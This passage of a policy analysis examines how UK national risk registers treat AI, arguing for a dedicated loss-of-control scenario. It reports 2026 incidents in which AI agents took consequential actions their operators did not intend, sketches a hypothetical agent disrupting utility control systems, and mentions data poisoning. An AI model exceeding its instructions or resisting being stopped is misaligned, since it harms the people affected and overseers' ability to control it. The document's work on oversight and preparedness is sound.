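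Antibiotics are one example from the committee's evidence. The UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China, and the UK's last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. Drug resistance and dependence on imports could each leave patients without a drug that works, and a hospital facing both would have fewer alternatives. The CRA has an entry on each, but its entry on antimicrobial resistance does not include supply chains among its example connections.

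The National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) proposes a cabinet minister who deals only with resilience, a single national strategy with measurable objectives, and regular stress tests across sectors. The minister could be accountable for chronic risks that fall between departments.

*Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee also wants the NSRA and the register to assess and test scenarios in which risks interact. Williams's consultancy has worked with the Cabinet Office on a similar approach. The committee's proposal would go further than the 2026 rule, under which owners explain how chronic risks influence one acute risk at a time. By convention, the government has two months to reply to a Lords committee report, so it has until mid-January 2027.

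## Artificial intelligence as a chronic risk and as a cause of emergencies

AI is the hardest of the government's four examples to classify. Some of its effects, such as lost jobs, build up over years. It can also make familiar emergencies worse, for example by helping criminals break into a hospital's computers. An AI system could even cause an emergency by itself if it took harmful actions nobody asked for. That would be an acute risk, which the government defines as a discrete event.

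### The 2023 register and its critics

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) stated that the implications of AI spanned chronic and acute risks. But its two examples, misinformation and lost competitiveness, are gradual, and neither would normally require the emergency services. None of the register's 89 risks had AI in its title, so planners had no scenario for acute harm caused by AI.

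In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, put AI first among ten areas for improvement. It objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, and said the government could have covered, for example, how AI might worsen accidents, cyber attacks and the spread of false information.

In all three examples, AI makes something else worse. The government could have met the objection by adding a few sentences to its existing entries, without writing a new scenario for AI. Some of CLTR's other points are better arguments for a separate entry. CLTR wanted the register to name the department or team accountable for each risk, especially where a risk cuts across departments, and asked how officials would check that lessons from exercises led to action. It also wanted officials to assess the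 country's vulnerability to each acute risk, including how fast the risk develops, as well as the risk's likelihood.

CLTR welcomed the longer assessment period for accidents and natural hazards, and the planned central function for monitoring AI. For chronic risks, it asked for an assessment with a 15-to-25-year horizon that included extreme risks. Two years later, the CRA met this request only in part. Its planning exercise has a 20-year horizon, but its entry on AI mostly covers less extreme harms.

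### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government's entry mainly covers frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks, though the government noted that many of the risks apply to other systems too. The harms described in the entry include unfair decisions by models trained on biased data, and "data poisoning", in which an attacker adds harmful material to a model's training data. Criminals can use AI for fraud and to produce images of child sexual abuse. If automation leaves fewer people in work, the government may also collect less income tax.

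The entry lists three vulnerabilities. Biased systems could particularly harm groups who already face discrimination, repetitive jobs in fields such as finance and insurance are easy to automate, and progress in AI could let less skilled attackers carry out cyber attacks.

The mitigations match these only loosely, and the three examples given would do little for workers who lose their jobs. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models and advises on their risks. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, brings together universities, industry and the intelligence agencies to improve cyber defences. The third example, the NHS AI Lab, is a health programme.

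Officials thought that disinformation made with AI could increase mistrust of government and the media in the short term, especially among people who had lost work. They also thought that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. Their longer-term uncertainties were how many jobs AI would displace or create, and whether an arms race between countries would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

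The diagram at the end of the entry connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people and the dominance of global technology companies. The other two are acute risks in which a person uses AI to cause harm intentionally: cyber attacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the second case, the concern is that somebody could use frontier AI to design a biological weapon.

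Officials did not discuss systems that act against their instructions or that people cannot stop. They came closest in the definition, where they remarked that AI might advance faster than safety measures. This is a serious omission in an entry about frontier models, since a system that can carry out long tasks alone can also go wrong for some time without anyone noticing. The risk owners who now have to draw on the CRA will therefore find nothing in it about loss of control.

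The only statistic in the entry is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. The government called this the current rate, but took it from a review published in 2023, so the figure was about two years old when the CRA came out. It is more reliable as a record of past growth than as a guide to the present. At that rate, training would use 8 to 16 times as much computing power after one year, and between 33,000 and a million times as much after five. If the doubling time were six months, the five-year increase would be about a thousandfold. Developers could sustain the faster rate only if their supply of chips, electricity and money grew at a similar pace.

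Computing power is an indirect measure of danger, so a planner would learn more from what the models can do, which AISI measures. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September 2026 that AISI's tests showed the length of cyber task that models could reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most recent models were well ahead of this trend. Even if the length had only doubled every five months, the tasks would have become about seven times longer in the 14 months after the government published the CRA.

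### The question about loss of control

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026). In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He wrote that officials keep every risk in the register under review so that its scenarios are the most appropriate for emergency planning. He added that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the CRA covered it.

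Jarvis then pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios. He ended with the government's commitment to protect people from the risks of advanced AI while making the most of its potential for growth and public services.

The reference to the CRA does not answer the question, because the CRA's AI entry leaves out the subject being asked about. The departmental register is a better answer. It seems to be what became of the central monitoring function promised in 2023, and it shows that officials had already written scenarios of this kind. But local resilience forums plan from the NSRA rather than one department's list. Jarvis also did not explain whether the scenarios had scores, or who would respond if one of them happened.

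Mohamed also asked the science department about its assessment of advanced AI. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative effects on society and national security. He listed AISI's concerns as cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous capabilities. Government researchers were therefore studying autonomy as a security risk, although the CRA had not mentioned it.

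### AI in the 2026 register

The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. In its guide to the register, the government again gave AI as an example of a chronic risk, and listed it among the chronic risks that risk owners must now consider when they update their acute risks. It gave the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and more efficient and lowering the skill an attacker needs.

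The new edition also added several entries on digital technology. "Digital resilience failure" draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Two entries cover disruption to data infrastructure, one from a cyber attack and the other from other causes. Others cover cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (Cabinet Office, 2026) links the new cyber risks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* that some of the scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

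As the government describes them in the guide and the press release, these new entries cover attackers, who may use AI, and failures of digital systems in general, but none has an AI system as its cause.

The digital entries rank high, with digital resilience failure and national disruption to data infrastructure each scoring 4 for both impact and likelihood. Flooding and heatwaves have the same impact score but a lower likelihood score.

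Any effect of AI on the older cyber risks is harder to see. The grouped entry for cyber attacks scored 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood in 2023 and has the same scores in 2026, although the government believes that AI has made attacks faster and easier. The two-year likelihood of an attack could quadruple, from 6% to 24%, and still score 4. In 2023 the position of a grouped entry was also an average of its members, so a rise in one kind of attack might not have changed it. Risk owners may well have explained the effect of AI in the text of their entries, but readers who look only at the matrix would not see it.

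The Cabinet Office discussed AI under "longer term challenges" in its progress report on the Resilience Action Plan, published the same day. Its examples were risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and the spread of fake news through realistic "deepfakes". It promised to "continue to explore" these challenges.

### The government's plans of autumn 2026

This position changed within two months. In his September statement, Narayan told Parliament about several cases over the summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported incidents. In each case the operators set a task, usually with some rules or background, and the agent worked for hours or days, deciding on its own how to do it.

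These incidents are more like industrial accidents than misuse by a person with bad intentions, which is the source of acute harm in the CRA's account of AI. Unlike industrial machinery, though, the AI systems chose their own methods.

On 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI. He wanted officials to be able to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. The government was still "developing our plans" with AISI, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

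In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said existing arrangements might not be enough because a major incident involving AI agents could "play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise. Three years earlier, CLTR had wanted officials to assess this speed of onset.

Narayan combined the new capability with measures to prevent incidents or limit their damage:

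- AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models. The government had been negotiating with developers and the United States to keep its access to powerful models before release.
- The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments.
- Ministers were considering how to strengthen the regime under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that it covers loss of control as well as AI-enabled attacks on essential services. One possibility was a way to identify and report near misses.
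- The government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help outsiders verify what developers claim about their systems.

An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance oversees the wider programme and reports to the Prime Minister. In 2021, when he was chief scientific adviser, Vallance told the Lords committee that a two-year outlook gives the wrong answer.

Near-miss reporting is the idea most directly relevant to the register. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended that the government reassess a risk after any near miss, which it can do only if it hears about near misses. Reports would also give officials some data on how often agents exceed their instructions. At present, officials depend largely on what developers and AISI choose to disclose.

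In November the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, because underinvestment in technology had left old weaknesses for AI to find. Officials also score malicious risks over a two-year period. The warning is consistent with the likelihood score of 4 for cyber attacks, because the score refers to the worst plausible attack and the warning was about attacks in general. But it suggests that risk owners should expect AI to affect their scenarios within the current assessment period.

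### Whether AI needs a scenario of its own

There is a good case for treating AI only as something that makes other risks worse. HM Government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper records, extra staff and somewhere to send its ambulances, whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent. A single entry for AI would also overlap with many others. Its owner would have to choose one scenario from fraud, cyber attacks, biological weapons and mass unemployment, and the resulting score would be a poor guide to the rest. The people who already assess cyber and biological attacks are better placed to judge how AI changes them.

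AI also changes so fast that a detailed scenario could be out of date before local planners had finished using it. A scenario based on the chatbots of 2023 would probably have needed rewriting by 2026.

These arguments work well against an entry for AI in general. They are much weaker against a narrow scenario for loss of control, because even if patients need much the same care whatever caused the failure, the work of stopping the cause differs. A storm passes on its own, but with an AI agent, responders would have to find out who was running it and on which computers, cut off its access to other systems and establish what it had changed, possibly while it was still working. They might need help outside working hours from a developer or cloud company abroad.

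In 2023 the UK Government wrote that it adds scenarios for a risk if they would have substantially different impacts or "require significantly different planning". The register has separate entries for a conventional attack on the electricity network, a cyber attack on it and an accidental failure, though all three involve power cuts. The government now believes that an incident with AI agents would need new expertise and capabilities, so loss of control seems to qualify for an additional scenario.

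An entry would also make responsibility clearer. The Cabinet Office says the department that leads on a risk must ensure that response and recovery plans exist. In October, Narayan listed the bodies working on the new capability but did not name the department that would take charge in a real incident. It would be better to decide this before an incident happens, particularly if it moves as quickly as the government fears.

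Departments and local forums can hold exercises for a risk that has no entry in the register, but an agreed scenario makes it easier for them to practise for the same event. The government's largest ever national exercise was for a pandemic, which has long had an entry. The government also plans a large home defence exercise for 2027, but the Cabinet Office says this will test "hybrid attacks" on the UK and the precise scenario will stay classified. The exercise might not cover an AI agent that causes damage without an enemy directing it.

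The scenario would stay current for longer if its owner described the event without the details of the model. For example, an AI agent that several utilities use for maintenance might disrupt their control systems, and the operators might need two days to find and stop every copy. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and eight "linked scenarios", and this could be another linked scenario, attached to digital resilience failure. The government can also revise the register when circumstances change. In 2026 it added seven risks and removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies.

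Likelihood would be the most difficult part, because the register sorts risks by whether somebody intends harm:

| Hypothetical event | Likely entry in the 2026 register | Assessment period |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to break into a water company | cyber attack on water infrastructure | two years |
| A faulty software update crashes computers across the country | digital resilience failure | five years |
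| An AI agent exceeds its instructions and shuts down a water company's systems | perhaps digital resilience failure, or loss of drinking water | presumably five years |

Nobody intends harm in the last case, so the five-year period would normally apply. But the government assesses malicious risks over two years because they can change quickly, and so can the risks from AI agents. If the trend AISI found continued, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become 28 times longer in two years and about 4,000 times longer in five. A five-year percentage likelihood based on that trend would be close to a guess.

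The owner could instead score loss of control over two years, as an exception, and mark the score as low confidence, which the method already allows. The register includes other risks with little history, such as a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. For loss of control, though, less serious incidents have already happened, so near-miss reports could soon help improve the estimate.
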